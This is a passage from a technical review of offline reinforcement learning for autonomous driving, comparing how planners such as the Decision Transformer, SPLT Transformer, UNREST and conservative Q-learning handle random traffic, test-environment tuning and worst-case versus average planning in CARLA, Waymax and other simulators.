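On NoCrash, IQL succeeded on 99.0 per cent of drives and the SPLT Transformer on 96.3 per cent, so the SPLT Transformer failed 3.7 times as often. IQL was also at a disadvantage, because Villaflor and colleagues ran it with default settings but tuned the settings of their own method, the SPLT Transformer.

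The Decision Transformer with a tuned target performed best on the Leaderboard routes, although the same model crashed in half the braking-car trials when its target was set to the maximum. Collision rates on the Leaderboard routes also don't clearly separate the methods, so they don't show that the worst-case planner was the safest.

CARLA's traffic may explain part of this. Its rule-driven cars stop for obstacles, so a policy that assumes other cars will cooperate is usually right. The braking-car task was designed to make that assumption fail half the time. When it seldom fails, as in CARLA, the methods are harder to tell apart.

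In a later paper, *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving*, Villaflor, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that leading systems on the Leaderboard avoided many of the difficult encounters by driving far below the speed limit. The simulator regularly sends pedestrians across the road at a constant speed, and a slow enough car never arrives in time to hit them. A low collision rate can therefore mean that a policy handles pedestrians well or only that it drives slowly.

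Other researchers can rerun most of this work with the public code, *SPLT Transformer*. It includes the toy task, the modified NoCrash environment and a set of simulated robot tasks, but its instructions do not list the Leaderboard experiment.

### What tuning on the test environment hides

The tuned Decision Transformer makes it hard to judge whether return conditioning is dangerous. With the right target it drove well in all three experiments, and it drove best on the Leaderboard routes. But the right target differed between experiments, at 0.86, 0.6 and 0.5 of the maximum return. Nothing in the log identifies those fractions. Villaflor and colleagues found each one by trying several targets in the test environment and keeping the one that worked.

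In a simulator, this search takes some computing time. On a road, trying a target that is too high means crashing, and the search has to try some of these to find the limit.

The practice is also common outside driving. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that papers on offline reinforcement learning often rely on extensive, undocumented testing in the target environment to choose their settings. It distinguishes *zero-shot* offline learning, in which a developer trains one policy and deploys it without any trial, from *pre-deployment policy selection*, in which the developer trains several policies, tries them all and deploys the best. The tuned Decision Transformer and the SPLT Transformer belong in the second category. IQL with default settings and the Decision Transformer aimed at the maximum return are much closer to zero-shot. In the braking-car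 task, that IQL policy scores 100 per cent and that Decision Transformer scores 50 per cent.

In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) asked whether a paper's conclusions would change if a practitioner could run more or fewer trials than the paper used, and found that the usual way of reporting results does not show this. Jackson and colleagues propose a protocol that does. It fixes the range of settings in advance, simulates a tuner that sees the return of a single episode per trial, and reports the chosen policy's true performance after each number of trials.

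Using that protocol, Jackson and colleagues found a problem that matters for driving. Among policies trained for a simulated hopping robot, one group scored higher than the rest in its best episodes but lower on average. They call these *distractor policies*. Early in tuning, while the tuner was trying each policy once, it became more likely to prefer a distractor as the trials went on.

An overconfident driving policy has this profile. Suppose, with the invented returns above, that half of the cars ahead brake and a tuner tries each driving style once. Close following scores 150 if the car ahead speeds away, more than hanging back can score, so the tuner picks the dangerous style half the time. More trials soon correct this mistake. But if only one car in twenty brakes, 20 trials of close following have a 36 per cent chance of including no braking car, and the tuner would then still choose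 the dangerous style.

Tuning can also change which method appears to be better. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained policies on 114 datasets from robot control, navigation and Atari games, using ten methods and nearly a million hours of processor time. On the 49 datasets where they could compare their tuned models with the original versions, tuning moved IQL ahead of batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. Behaviour cloning, which usually ranks near the bottom in such comparisons, also did better than that ranking suggests, though no method was best everywhere.

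None of those datasets is a driving log, so the study doesn't show how a tuned IQL would have done in CARLA, but it does give reason to doubt the 2022 rankings. Of the findings, the Decision Transformer's failure when given the maximum return as its target depends least on tuning, because that target comes straight from the log and is what practitioners commonly use.

### What a worst-case rule loses by ignoring probabilities

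The SPLT Transformer's world model gives every code the same prior probability, and the planner does not account for how likely each future is. The planner therefore chooses the same plan whether the car ahead brakes in half of all drives or in one in a million, as long as the world model can generate the braking.

Economists argued about this kind of rule long before anyone applied it to cars. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so anyone who judges by worst outcomes must take the dull job, no matter how safe the flight or how good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, "you could never drive over a bridge".

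Harsanyi accepts that the worst-case rule sometimes gives sensible advice, but only when following it yields an expected result that is the highest possible or close to it. The braking-car experiment meets this condition because half of the cars brake, so hanging back is better both on average and in the worst case.

Planning for the worst case has a real advantage for a developer who trusts neither the crash statistics nor the reward. Maximising the average requires a sound estimate of how often the car ahead brakes and a sensible penalty for hitting it, and either can be wrong. With the invented returns, close following has the higher average whenever fewer than 24 per cent of cars brake, so a policy that maximises the average would accept a crash in almost one drive out of four, because 100 points is far too small a penalty. Under the worst-case rule, the car hangs back regardless, and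 it would do the same if the engineer had set the penalty at 1,000.

Planning for the worst case has a drawback when the cautious option is to stay put. In the earlier invented turn, waiting is never worth less than 5 points and going can lose 100, so a vehicle following the worst-case rule waits even if 999,999 drivers in a million would yield. At a busy junction, some approaching driver could always speed up, so the vehicle might never leave. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in its CARLA tests, the SPLT Transformer had the best score for avoiding infractions but completed less than half of the route distance.

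The rule also stops being useful once every plan contains some imagined crash. With a reward for distance and a fixed crash penalty, each plan's lowest score is about −100 plus the distance covered before the impact, so the planner would choose whichever plan gets furthest before it crashes.

How often that happens depends on which futures the model can generate. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) addresses this problem in a planner that searches a learned model for the most harmful disturbance. In one of its examples, driving straight is safe under every plausible disturbance, but an implausible one can steer the simulated vehicle into an obstacle and make the safe action look dangerous. A worst-case planner therefore needs a limit on which futures count as possible, and any such limit reintroduces a judgement about likelihood.

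### Between the average and the worst case

A planner can account for bad outcomes without basing its choice on the single worst one. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) plans for small robots that move among people and other obstacles, and scores each command by conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst futures. Han and Zhu use this measure because planning for the single worst future can make the robot brake, hesitate or never finish over one extreme and improbable case, while a plain average can hide rare dangers.

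In the invented turn, where going earns 10 or −100 and waiting earns 5 or 10, the three rules choose differently.

| Drivers who do not yield | Highest average | Best average over the worst 5% | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 1 in 100 | Go | Wait | Wait |
| 1 in 1,000 | Go | Go | Wait |

Of the three, only the tail average makes the car wait at a risk of 1 in 100 and go at 1 in 1,000. Whether it switches at the right level of risk depends on the 5 per cent figure, which an engineer has to choose.

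Han and Zhu's experiments offer weak support for the tail average. In simulated bottlenecks, their planner reached the goal in all 60 runs, and a version that used average risk reached it in 59. Both versions passed their commands through a safety filter that checked the space around the robot. Without the filter, the tail-average planner succeeded in 18 per cent of runs and collided in 47 per cent, so most of the safety in that test came from the filter.

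A 2024 planner by Villaflor, the braking-car paper's lead author, and colleagues maximises the expected reward instead of planning for the worst case. It still uses discrete codes for different kinds of driving behaviour. For each of eight possible behaviours of the ego vehicle, it simulates eight futures, sampling the other drivers' behaviour according to its predicted probability. It then takes the first step of the behaviour with the highest average reward and plans again.

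Villaflor and colleagues report that this planner avoids the *frozen robot problem*. They describe this problem in planners that predict other cars' paths without allowing for how those cars will react. If such a planner is very unsure what nearby drivers will do, the only perfectly safe action is to do nothing. The researchers write that earlier CARLA benchmarks rarely measured whether a vehicle was assertive enough, so they built ten merging scenarios in dense traffic, ran each with 20 different traffic arrangements, and counted long stops as failures.

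| Planner | Reached the goal | Stood still too long |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, other cars react | 96.5% | 2.2% |
| Expected reward, other cars' paths fixed | 78.3% | 20.5% |
| PlanT, an imitation planner | 67.2% | 30.7% |
| Imitation with several behaviours | 50.2% | 46.5% |
| Rule-based autopilot | 85.5% | 1.5% |

Nearly all the remaining drives ended in crashes. The autopilot crashed in 13 per cent of its drives, and the others in 1 to 4 per cent of theirs. If the test had counted only crashes, the imitation planners would have looked almost as good as the best system.

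The top two planners in the table use the same learned model and the same expected reward. They differ in whether the imagined traffic responds when the ego vehicle starts to merge. A planner that predicts other cars will hold their course finds no way to merge and waits, so a vehicle can freeze even without a worst-case rule. The experiment did not include a worst-case planner, so it does not measure how much more freezing worst-case planning would cause.

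The better planner succeeds by expecting some drivers to make room. An overconfident policy expects this too, but misjudges how many will. CARLA's traffic manager controls the other cars in these scenarios, with randomly chosen speeds and safety distances, and the training data came from the same simulated traffic. A planner that learned how readily those cars give way could be badly wrong about human drivers.

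Eight imagined futures can also miss a rare danger. If a nearby driver has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to yield, all eight samples will show the driver yielding about two times in three, and the average will not reflect the danger. Planning again at every step makes it more likely that a sample will include the refusal, but by then the vehicle may already have started to merge. The SPLT Transformer would evaluate the refusal every time, provided that its world model had a code for it.

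## Experiments that estimate uncertainty while driving

A planner that always prepares for the worst case can freeze, and one that averages over possible futures needs the probability of each. UNREST, an uncertainty-aware version of the Decision Transformer, estimates at each moment how much the outcome depends on chance. It aims for a high return where chance matters little and copies the recorded driver elsewhere. Li and colleagues first posted the method in 2023 and published it in conference proceedings in 2025. In their CARLA experiment, the SPLT Transformer completed less than half of the route distance.

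### Measuring how much chance just mattered

The Decision Transformer's target covers the rest of the drive, including lucky and unlucky events long after the current decision. Li and colleagues found that the return over the next 1,000 steps was much harder to predict than that over the next 100, which last ten seconds. Yet policies that maximised the return over 100, 500 or 1,000 steps drove about equally well. A shorter target could therefore exclude much of the luck without making the policy short-sighted.

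To decide where the target should end, Li and colleagues train two transformers to predict the return. The first sees the states and actions up to the previous step, and the second also sees the newest state. Each outputs a probability distribution, built from an ensemble of five networks. The uncertainty score is the divergence between the two:

$$u_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(R_t \mid \tau_{<t})\,\big\|\,p(R_t \mid \tau_{<t}, s_t)\big).$$

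Here $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ on, $\tau_{<t}$ is the sequence of earlier states and actions, and $s_t$ is the current state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose the first model predicts a return of 40 with a standard deviation of 10. The oncoming driver then slows down, and the second model predicts 50 with a standard deviation of 3. If both distributions are normal, the score is 9.4, well above the threshold of 3 that Li and colleagues chose. On an empty road, the newest state might change the predicted return only from 40 to 41, which gives a score of 0.005. Most scores in their data are below 0.0001.

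Li and colleagues call the score conditional mutual information, but the standard quantity of that name differs in two ways. It averages over all possible next states, and it measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which would give 1.2 for the driver who slows down. A threshold of 3 therefore suits their score but not the standard one.

### Cutting the recordings

The scores divide each recording into certain and uncertain parts. Each certain part runs until the first step with a score above the threshold. The uncertain part that follows ends after about two seconds without another such step.

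When a part is certain, the target is the reward from the current step to the end of that part, and the model also receives the number of steps left. When a part is uncertain, a blank marker replaces the target, so the model learns to imitate the recorded driver. Li and colleagues also give the model a coarse version of the full return as optional long-range guidance.

In the invented turn where going earns 10 or −100 and waiting earns 5 or 10, the Decision Transformer with a target of 10 goes 82 per cent of the time. If UNREST treats the junction as uncertain, it goes 50 per cent of the time, as the recorded drivers did. This raises the expected return from 0.3 to 2.5, but always waiting would earn 6 on average. Li and colleagues describe this mode as cautious, although it is only as cautious as the recorded drivers.

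The cut may also come too late. The score measures what has just become clear from the newest state, so the risky decision can fall in the certain part before the cut. With the invented returns for the braking-car task, close following earns 15 points per second and hanging back earns 12 while the car ahead drives on normally. If it becomes clear after five seconds whether that car will brake, the short-range returns are 75 for close following and 60 for hanging back, and neither includes the crash. A high target therefore favours close following, and imitation starts when the ego vehicle may already be too close to stop.

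In the driving examples that Li and colleagues show, the uncertainty score often rises early enough to help, as the vehicle approaches a traffic light or turn but before it begins the maneuver. Surprises at these places can be predicted from the map, unlike a car braking without warning on an open road.

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee, a version of the bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved for return conditioning. Their bound grows with the square of the number of steps in the short-range target, rather than in the whole drive, so cutting that number from 1,000 to 100 makes the bound 100 times smaller. But the guarantee holds only if surprises are rare within the parts of a drive judged certain. Li and colleagues argue that a low enough score implies this, but they don't show that a threshold of 3 is low enough.

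### The planning loop

Before a drive, UNREST receives a target for the full return. At each step it then does the following:

1. It subtracts the reward just earned from the full target.
2. If the previous short-range target has run out, or the previous state was uncertain, it sets a new span of 100 steps. A separate model predicts the distribution of returns over that span, and the 70th percentile becomes the new short-range target. Otherwise, UNREST shortens the span by one step and subtracts the reward from the existing target.
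3. It finds the five recorded states most similar to the present one and averages their uncertainty scores. If the average is above the threshold, it replaces the short-range target with the blank marker.
4. It chooses an action, the vehicle carries it out, and the loop starts again.

The lookup in step 3 compares lists of 37 numbers, such as the vehicle's speed and its distances to the car ahead and to the next red light. It always finds five neighbours, even if none is close. An unfamiliar situation therefore gets the scores of the situations most like it, and can be treated as certain. UNREST estimates aleatoric uncertainty and does not detect a lack of data.

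Step 2 is also still somewhat optimistic. The 70th percentile is a better result than usual, so if other drivers cause part of the spread in returns, the policy's target still depends partly on luck. A fixed span of ten seconds can also run past the next uncertain moment, which the training targets never did.

### What the CARLA study found

Li and colleagues recorded 30 hours of driving by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in four towns. They randomized the other vehicles' speed ranges and the distances at which those vehicles detected obstacles, so some drivers were fast and inattentive and others slow and careful. The ego vehicle could not observe which kind it was facing. They ran tests in one of the training towns and in a fifth, unseen town, on routes set up like those of the CARLA Leaderboard.

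In the table, the first number in each cell is for the training town and the second for the unseen town. Higher is better in every column, and the infraction score falls with each collision or traffic offence.

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNREST | 63.5 / 62.9 | 54.5 / 57.5 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 70.2 / 62.9 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.3 / 54.8 | 45.9 / 52.0 | 78.4 / 77.0 | 63.6 / 56.0 |
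| SPLT Transformer | 57.8 / 56.4 | 23.1 / 39.5 | 36.7 / 48.2 | 73.9 / 70.7 |
| IQL | 55.9 / 52.2 | 50.2 / 44.2 | 77.2 / 68.8 | 68.4 / 62.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 55.2 / 47.6 | 48.0 / 46.4 | 82.6 / 81.8 | 57.4 / 47.3 |
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 / 45.6 | 37.9 / 36.3 | 79.7 / 77.1 | 54.5 / 47.0 |
| Autopilot (the expert) | 74.0 / 75.3 | 65.4 / 68.6 | 84.2 / 95.8 | 82.8 / 77.5 |

These are averages over three random seeds, which is enough to support the claim that UNREST outperforms the Decision Transformer. If the seeds count as independent runs, the 95 per cent interval for its lead over the Decision Transformer in driving score is about 2 to 15 points in the training town and 6 to 24 in the unseen one. Three seeds can't establish that UNREST beats every rival. Its lead over the Trajectory Transformer in the training town is 5.2 points (interval −2 to 13), and its lead over the SPLT Transformer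 in the unseen town is 6.5 points (interval −6 to 19).

The competing methods were also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues ran them with default settings, while UNREST used the span and threshold that produced the best driving of the values they tested.

The Decision Transformer may have scored poorly because the randomness made the return useless to it, not because of optimism bias. In the unseen town it drove only slightly better than behaviour cloning, and Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned to ignore its target return because the target gave so little information about which actions were good. A policy that ignores its target can't be biased towards lucky outcomes by it.

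The study also tested ESPER, which replaces each return with the average for similar behaviour, on a driving task. ESPER scored 54.8 in the training town, no better than the Decision Transformer, and 51.2 in the unseen town, which was slightly better. Li and colleagues attribute the weak results to ESPER's adversarial training, which may work poorly on long and complex drives.

### Which part of UNREST does the work

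When Li and colleagues switched off the uncertainty estimate at test time, the driving score fell from 63.5 to 55.1 in the training town and from 62.9 to 54.0 in the unseen one. This is the most direct evidence that the estimate matters during driving. But some of the drop may come from unfamiliar inputs, because the altered policy received a return target in uncertain states, where training had always supplied a blank.

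The altered policy's infraction score in the training town fell by 5 points, while its route completion fell from 83.8 to 52.6 per cent, so faster driving and more crashes do not fully describe how its behaviour changed.

A simpler version of UNREST cuts every recording into pieces of 100 steps, regardless of where the uncertain moments are. It scored 59.2 and 58.5, compared with 55.2 and 47.6 for the Decision Transformer. Shortening the target alone therefore accounted for about 11 of the 15 points that UNREST gained over the Decision Transformer in the unseen town. Removing the coarse full return from UNREST made little difference, with scores of 64.5 and 61.8.

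Another version replaced the lookup with a hand-written rule that marked a state as uncertain if, for example, a traffic light was near. This version had the best infraction scores of any UNREST variant, 72.6 and 72.5, but the vehicle completed only 43.8 per cent of the route distance in the training town. Even a policy that falls back on imitating a competent driver can stop making progress if it does so too often.

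UNREST was also tested outside driving, on simulated walking and running. On nine standard datasets, where chance plays almost no part, it averaged 73.0 and the Decision Transformer 74.7. On three versions with added randomness, UNREST scored 8 to 15 points higher each time. Cutting up the recordings seems to lower scores slightly when actions have predictable results and raise them when they don't.

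All of the driving evidence comes from one simulator, CARLA. The test in an unseen town covers new roads but not new drivers, because CARLA controls the traffic in both towns. Li and colleagues believe their approach can close the gap between simulation and real roads, but they did not test this.

### High reward on short drives

The Trajectory Transformer earned 0.74 points per time step in the training town, the most of any planner and slightly more than the autopilot's 0.72. UNREST earned 0.64. But the Trajectory Transformer succeeded on 45.9 per cent of routes, compared with 54.5 per cent for UNREST.

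The reward explains much of this. A vehicle earns close to 1 point per step for driving at its desired speed in the middle of its lane, and loses 10 for a collision or a traffic violation. At ten steps per second, the penalty for a crash cancels out about one second of good driving. A crash also ends the drive, so the vehicle earns no later rewards, but the total divided by the number of steps does not reflect that loss.

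Suppose a fast policy earns 0.8 per step and crashes after 20 seconds, while a slower one earns 0.65 per step, reaches its destination after 100 seconds and receives a 10-point bonus. The fast policy has a higher average reward per step (0.75 versus 0.66) but a lower total return (150 versus 660).

Li and colleagues describe the Trajectory Transformer as aggressive, with frequent infractions that cut its drives short. In the unseen town it often misjudged the speed of the car ahead and hit it, and its reward per step fell to 0.64. This fits the theory's prediction for a search that ranks imagined futures by their best result. But the misjudged speeds may also be ordinary prediction errors in unfamiliar surroundings, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations. The Trajectory Transformer also had a better infraction score than the Decision Transformer in both towns, so the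 study doesn't show that searching for the best future produced the most dangerous driving.

### Why the SPLT Transformer stopped

In Li and colleagues' tests, the SPLT Transformer had the best infraction score of all the learned planners but by far the lowest route completion, at 36.7 per cent. They report that it stood still in many situations. When Villaflor and colleagues tested the same method on their own CARLA routes, it completed 94.6 per cent of the distance, with a driving score of 68.5. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap in completion.

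One difference is that Villaflor and colleagues searched for settings that worked on their routes, while Li and colleagues used the defaults from the public code, whose instructions don't cover the Leaderboard experiment. A planner that chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome is sensitive to these settings, because the number of latent codes and the length of the predicted drives determine which dangerous outcomes it can take into account.

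The traffic may also have made the vehicle wait more. Li and colleagues included fast drivers who notice obstacles late, and the ego vehicle couldn't tell them from careful ones. If the world model had a code that represented such drivers, the planner would have prepared for every nearby car to behave like one. In this traffic, a worst-case rule gives the vehicle a reason to wait almost everywhere.

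The reward also did little to discourage waiting. In the training town, the SPLT Transformer averaged 0.55 points per step, close to UNREST's 0.64, but covered less than half as much of the route. Under this reward, a waiting car gains little per step by starting to move, while a predicted crash ends the drive and any further reward.

Lack of data is a less likely cause. Li and colleagues trained on about 1.1 million steps, and Villaflor and colleagues on about 1.2 million. The planner also froze more in the town it had trained on than in the unseen one, which suggests that the freezing came more from how it weighed familiar risks, or from the difficulty of that town's roads, than from unfamiliar surroundings.

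Some of the reported scores are inconsistent with CARLA's formula for the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of a route completed by a penalty of at most 1. The average driving score therefore can't exceed the average completion, but the SPLT Transformer has a reported driving score of 57.8 and a completion of 36.7. The version of UNREST with the hand-written rule has the same problem, at 62.1 and 43.8, so a single misprint is an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues must have calculated at least one of the two measures in some other way.

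By the official formula, the SPLT Transformer could have scored at most 36.7 in the training town, which would move it from third place among the learned planners to last. This correction would strengthen the case that it froze, but it also makes the other planners' driving scores less certain. Repeating the test with default settings and then with tuned ones, using the same routes, traffic and scoring code, would show how much of the disagreement comes from tuning.

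### Uncertainty as a training weight

In later work, Abouelazm and colleagues train a driving policy online and also test an estimate of randomness as a safety guard while the vehicle drives. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025) cites UNREST and addresses planning under randomness more generally.

*An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty only in training. The vehicle has to enter a two-lane roundabout and leave by the opposite exit. Twice a second it can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes to either side. The log contains 5,400 drives by a planner that searches through simulated futures, so most of the recorded decisions are good.

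Zhang and colleagues first train an ordinary Decision Transformer, the *teacher*. At each recorded step they measure how evenly the teacher spreads its probability over the five actions, using the entropy

$$H_t = -\sum_a p_t(a)\ln p_t(a).$$

The entropy is 0 if the teacher assigns all the probability to one action and about 1.61 if it assigns equal probability to all five. A second model, the *student*, has the same design and trains on the same log, but its training gives more weight to steps with higher entropy. The weighting is meant to make the student learn more from rare, difficult moments, which would otherwise have little influence because the log contains so much easy driving.

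Each method then drove 400 times through the roundabout.

| Method | Reached the exit | Collided | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-weighted Decision Transformer | 98.75% | 1.25% | 15.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 94.0% | 6.0% | 15.0 |
| Soft actor-critic (trained online) | 60.0% | 1.5% | 10.4 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 14.0% | 49.0% | 7.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | 41.25% | 7.9 |

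The weighted model crashed 5 times and the plain model 24 times, a difference too large to be explained by chance variation in the test drives. Soft actor-critic crashed almost as rarely as the weighted model, but it often waited at the entrance when there was plenty of room to merge.

It is less clear that the weighting caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues set the weights so that the most uncertain step counts only 1.3 times as much as the least uncertain. In test drives, the plain model's entropy averaged 1.15 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so most steps would get nearly the same weight. Such a small change seems unlikely to prevent four crashes out of five. Results can also differ between training runs of the same model, and they don't report repeated runs that would show by how much.

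Their conclusion describes a policy that chooses safer manoeuvres when its predictions are less certain. The method doesn't do this, because the student receives no measure of uncertainty while driving. The introduction to the project's final report, *Integrating Occupancy Grids with Spatial-Temporal Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Vehicle Control* (Redmill, Zhang and Yurtsever, 2025), says the method gives uncertain actions less weight, but the report's abstract and the paper's equations give uncertain states more weight.

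Zhang and colleagues call the entropy epistemic uncertainty, but it can be high because the teacher's training data contained few similar states, because the expert acted differently in states that look alike, or because two actions are equally good. More data would resolve only the first kind of uncertainty.

The weighting doesn't correct for luck either, since the student still conditions on the full return. The roundabout test is unlikely to reveal this problem because the expert made few bad decisions that happened to end well. The other cars follow the intelligent driver model with slightly varied settings, so they brake for a vehicle in front of them. These conditions may also partly explain the poor result for conservative Q-learning, as *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that the method excels when the environment is highly random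 and the data are poor.

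## Planners trained on logs of real driving

Most of the experiments so far trained policies on simulated traffic. Logs of human driving are harder to learn from because they contain very few crashes and the recorded drivers reacted to things the sensors may have missed. Even so, offline RL has done much better than behavior cloning on such logs.

### Conservative Q-learning on Waymo data

Guillen-Perez compared conservative Q-learning (CQL) with three versions of behaviour cloning, using about 200,000 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The strongest cloned policy had the same transformer network as the CQL policy. Each policy then drove in 1,000 unseen scenes in the Waymax simulator.

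| Policy | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Cloning, separate encoders for cars, lanes and other objects | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Cloning, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| CQL, transformer | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

Guillen-Perez claims in the abstract a success rate 3.2 times that of the best cloned policy and a collision rate 7.4 times lower. The table gives 3.1 and 7.6.

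The reward partly makes up for the lack of crashes in the log. It includes a penalty that grows as the time to a collision with the vehicle in front falls below 2.5 seconds, so CQL can learn from drivers who followed too closely. The penalty covers only vehicles in front, so a car approaching from the side does not trigger it.

CQL's advantage also depends on how good the cloned policies were. Guillen-Perez reports that the cloned transformer policy overfitted its training data. The best cloned policy that Fu and colleagues tested in Waymax collided in 4.6 per cent of drives, close to CQL's 4.1 per cent, although the two set-ups differ. At least 41.5 per cent of the CQL drives neither succeeded nor ended in a collision or off the road. Guillen-Perez doesn't explain what happened in them or report how far the vehicles travelled, so some of CQL's safety may have come from slow driving.

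Guillen-Perez doesn't state whether the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements or reacted to the policy. Waymax allows both, and in Fu and colleagues' experiment the choice changed the collision rate of one set of policies almost fourfold. Reactive cars may have braked and prevented some crashes. Replayed cars would have made room for the policy wherever they had made room for the recorded driver.

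A follow-up, *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025), shows how much the result depends on the set-up. Plain CQL was trained with a different network and reward, and this time it collided in 16.0 per cent of drives and left the road in 29.5 per cent. The paper tests whether a policy improves if it trains more often on difficult moments. To find them, Guillen-Perez trained five small cloned policies on different parts of the log and measured how much their actions differed at each step. CQL then trained more often on the steps where they differed most.

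This reduced collisions from 16.0 to 5.5 per cent of drives and raised the success rate from 63.5 to 81.0 per cent. Average progress also rose, from 19 to 30 metres, so the policy didn't become safer by standing still. Training more often on steps where the recorded driver did something unusual worked almost as well, with collisions in 6.5 per cent of drives. Every percentage in these results is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests either rounding or a test on 200 scenes instead of the stated 1,000. In either case, the fall from 16.0 per cent is too large to be chance, but the difference between 5.5 and 6.5 per cent could be.

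In one motorway merge from the follow-up, plain CQL accelerates into a space that another vehicle already occupies. The policy trained on difficult moments merges ahead of the same vehicle with room to spare. The crash looks like overconfidence, but one scene isn't enough to tell whether the policy expected the other driver to give way or misjudged the gap.

Both studies also gave the policy points along the path that the recorded driver went on to take. At a junction, points that continue through the turn show that the driver completed it, which usually means oncoming traffic left room. If the points are evenly spaced in time, they also show when the driver slowed down. When traffic is replayed, a policy could use these points to turn at the right moment without judging the oncoming driver.

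### Adding crashes to the log

Another way to deal with a lack of crashes is to create them in a simulator. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) does this for a policy that perceives the road only through cameras. The simulator, NeuroNCAP, generates realistic camera images from real drives in the nuScenes dataset. Noguchi and Yamamoto ran imperfect policies in it, added random noise to the planned paths, and recorded the results, including crashes. They then trained the offline policy on this fixed set of recordings.

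The policy chooses among 4,096 possible paths, and a critic estimates the return of each. An imitation term keeps the policy from favouring paths whose value the critic overestimates. The log contains crashes that the policy should not imitate, so Noguchi and Yamamoto built a safer reference from the original human drives. For each position of the simulated vehicle, they find the two nearest points on the human driver's route, blend the paths that the driver took from there, and train the policy to imitate the available path closest to the blend.

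The policies were tested on 137 ordinary scenes and 20 dangerous ones, in which a vehicle approaches from the side or front, or stands in the way.

| Training | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Crashes, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RL without imitation | 21.6% | not reported | 87.3% |
| Offline RL, copying the policies in the log | 16.0% | 69.3% | 17.9% |
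| Copying the human reference, no RL | 31.8% | 66.4% | 38.2% |
| Offline RL with the human reference | 52.8% | 51.1% | 29.9% |
| As above, with random driving in the log | 72.0% | 35.8% | 74.7% |

The policy trained without imitation crashed in 87.3 per cent of the dangerous scenes. Noguchi and Yamamoto attribute this to overestimated values for unfamiliar actions. The policy also drove jerkily and completed little of its route in ordinary traffic, so its problem was poor driving in general rather than a specific expectation that other people would cooperate.

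The policy in the last row comes closer to overconfidence. It had the fewest crashes in ordinary scenes and completed more of its route than any other policy, but it crashed in three out of four dangerous scenes. A developer who tested only in ordinary traffic would have chosen it.

Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that random driving fills the log with absurd actions, such as swerving on a straight road, so driving straight looks good by comparison. They didn't test this idea, and a well-trained critic would estimate the value of driving straight from the results of driving straight, regardless of the alternatives.

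The effect of the log's contents is hard to predict. With a slightly stronger imitation term, a planner trained on a mix of moderately and strongly noisy driving crashed in 28.1 per cent of dangerous scenes. Adding a third batch with less noise raised this to 51.2 per cent. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so part of the difference may be due to chance. A larger crash penalty didn't reliably help. Raising it from 5 to 10 points cut the crash rate in dangerous scenes from 46.2 to 28.1 per cent, but at 20 points the rate rose to 37.2 per cent.

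Training for reward can also make a policy unsafe in scenes it used to handle safely. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) retrained an existing policy on the kinds of scenes it had handled badly, using ordinary rather than offline RL. In tests on nuPlan, the retrained policy drove safely in 45.5 per cent of the scenes where the original had been unsafe, but in only 59.5 per cent of those where the original had been safe.

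### A common manoeuvre that does not fit the traffic

The usual constraints in offline RL keep the policy close to what recorded drivers did. Selim and colleagues point out that this may not be enough in traffic, because a path can be common in the log and still not fit what the surrounding drivers did on a particular occasion. They call this problem *interaction distribution shift*.

Let $\tau_e$ be the path that the ego vehicle took in the recording, $\tau_a$ the paths of the surrounding road users, and $\hat\tau_e$ a new path that the policy proposes in the same scene $s$. Selim and colleagues measure how much less common the new combination is than the recorded one, and split the result into two parts:

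$$\ln\frac{p(\tau_e,\tau_a\mid s)}{p(\hat\tau_e,\tau_a\mid s)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{p(\tau_e\mid s)}{p(\hat\tau_e\mid s)}}_{\text{ego part}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p(\tau_a\mid s,\tau_e)}{p(\tau_a\mid s,\hat\tau_e)}}_{\text{interaction part}}.$$

The ego part is large if recorded drivers seldom took the proposed path. The interaction part is large if the surrounding traffic seldom behaved this way when drivers did take that path. It is zero if other road users behave the same way whatever the ego vehicle does.

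A hypothetical log of 1,000 merges from similar slip roads shows the difference. In each merge, the driver joined the motorway ahead of or behind an approaching car, which either slowed down or kept its speed.

| Ego vehicle | Other car slowed | Other car kept its speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged ahead | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Merged behind | 60 | 540 | 600 |

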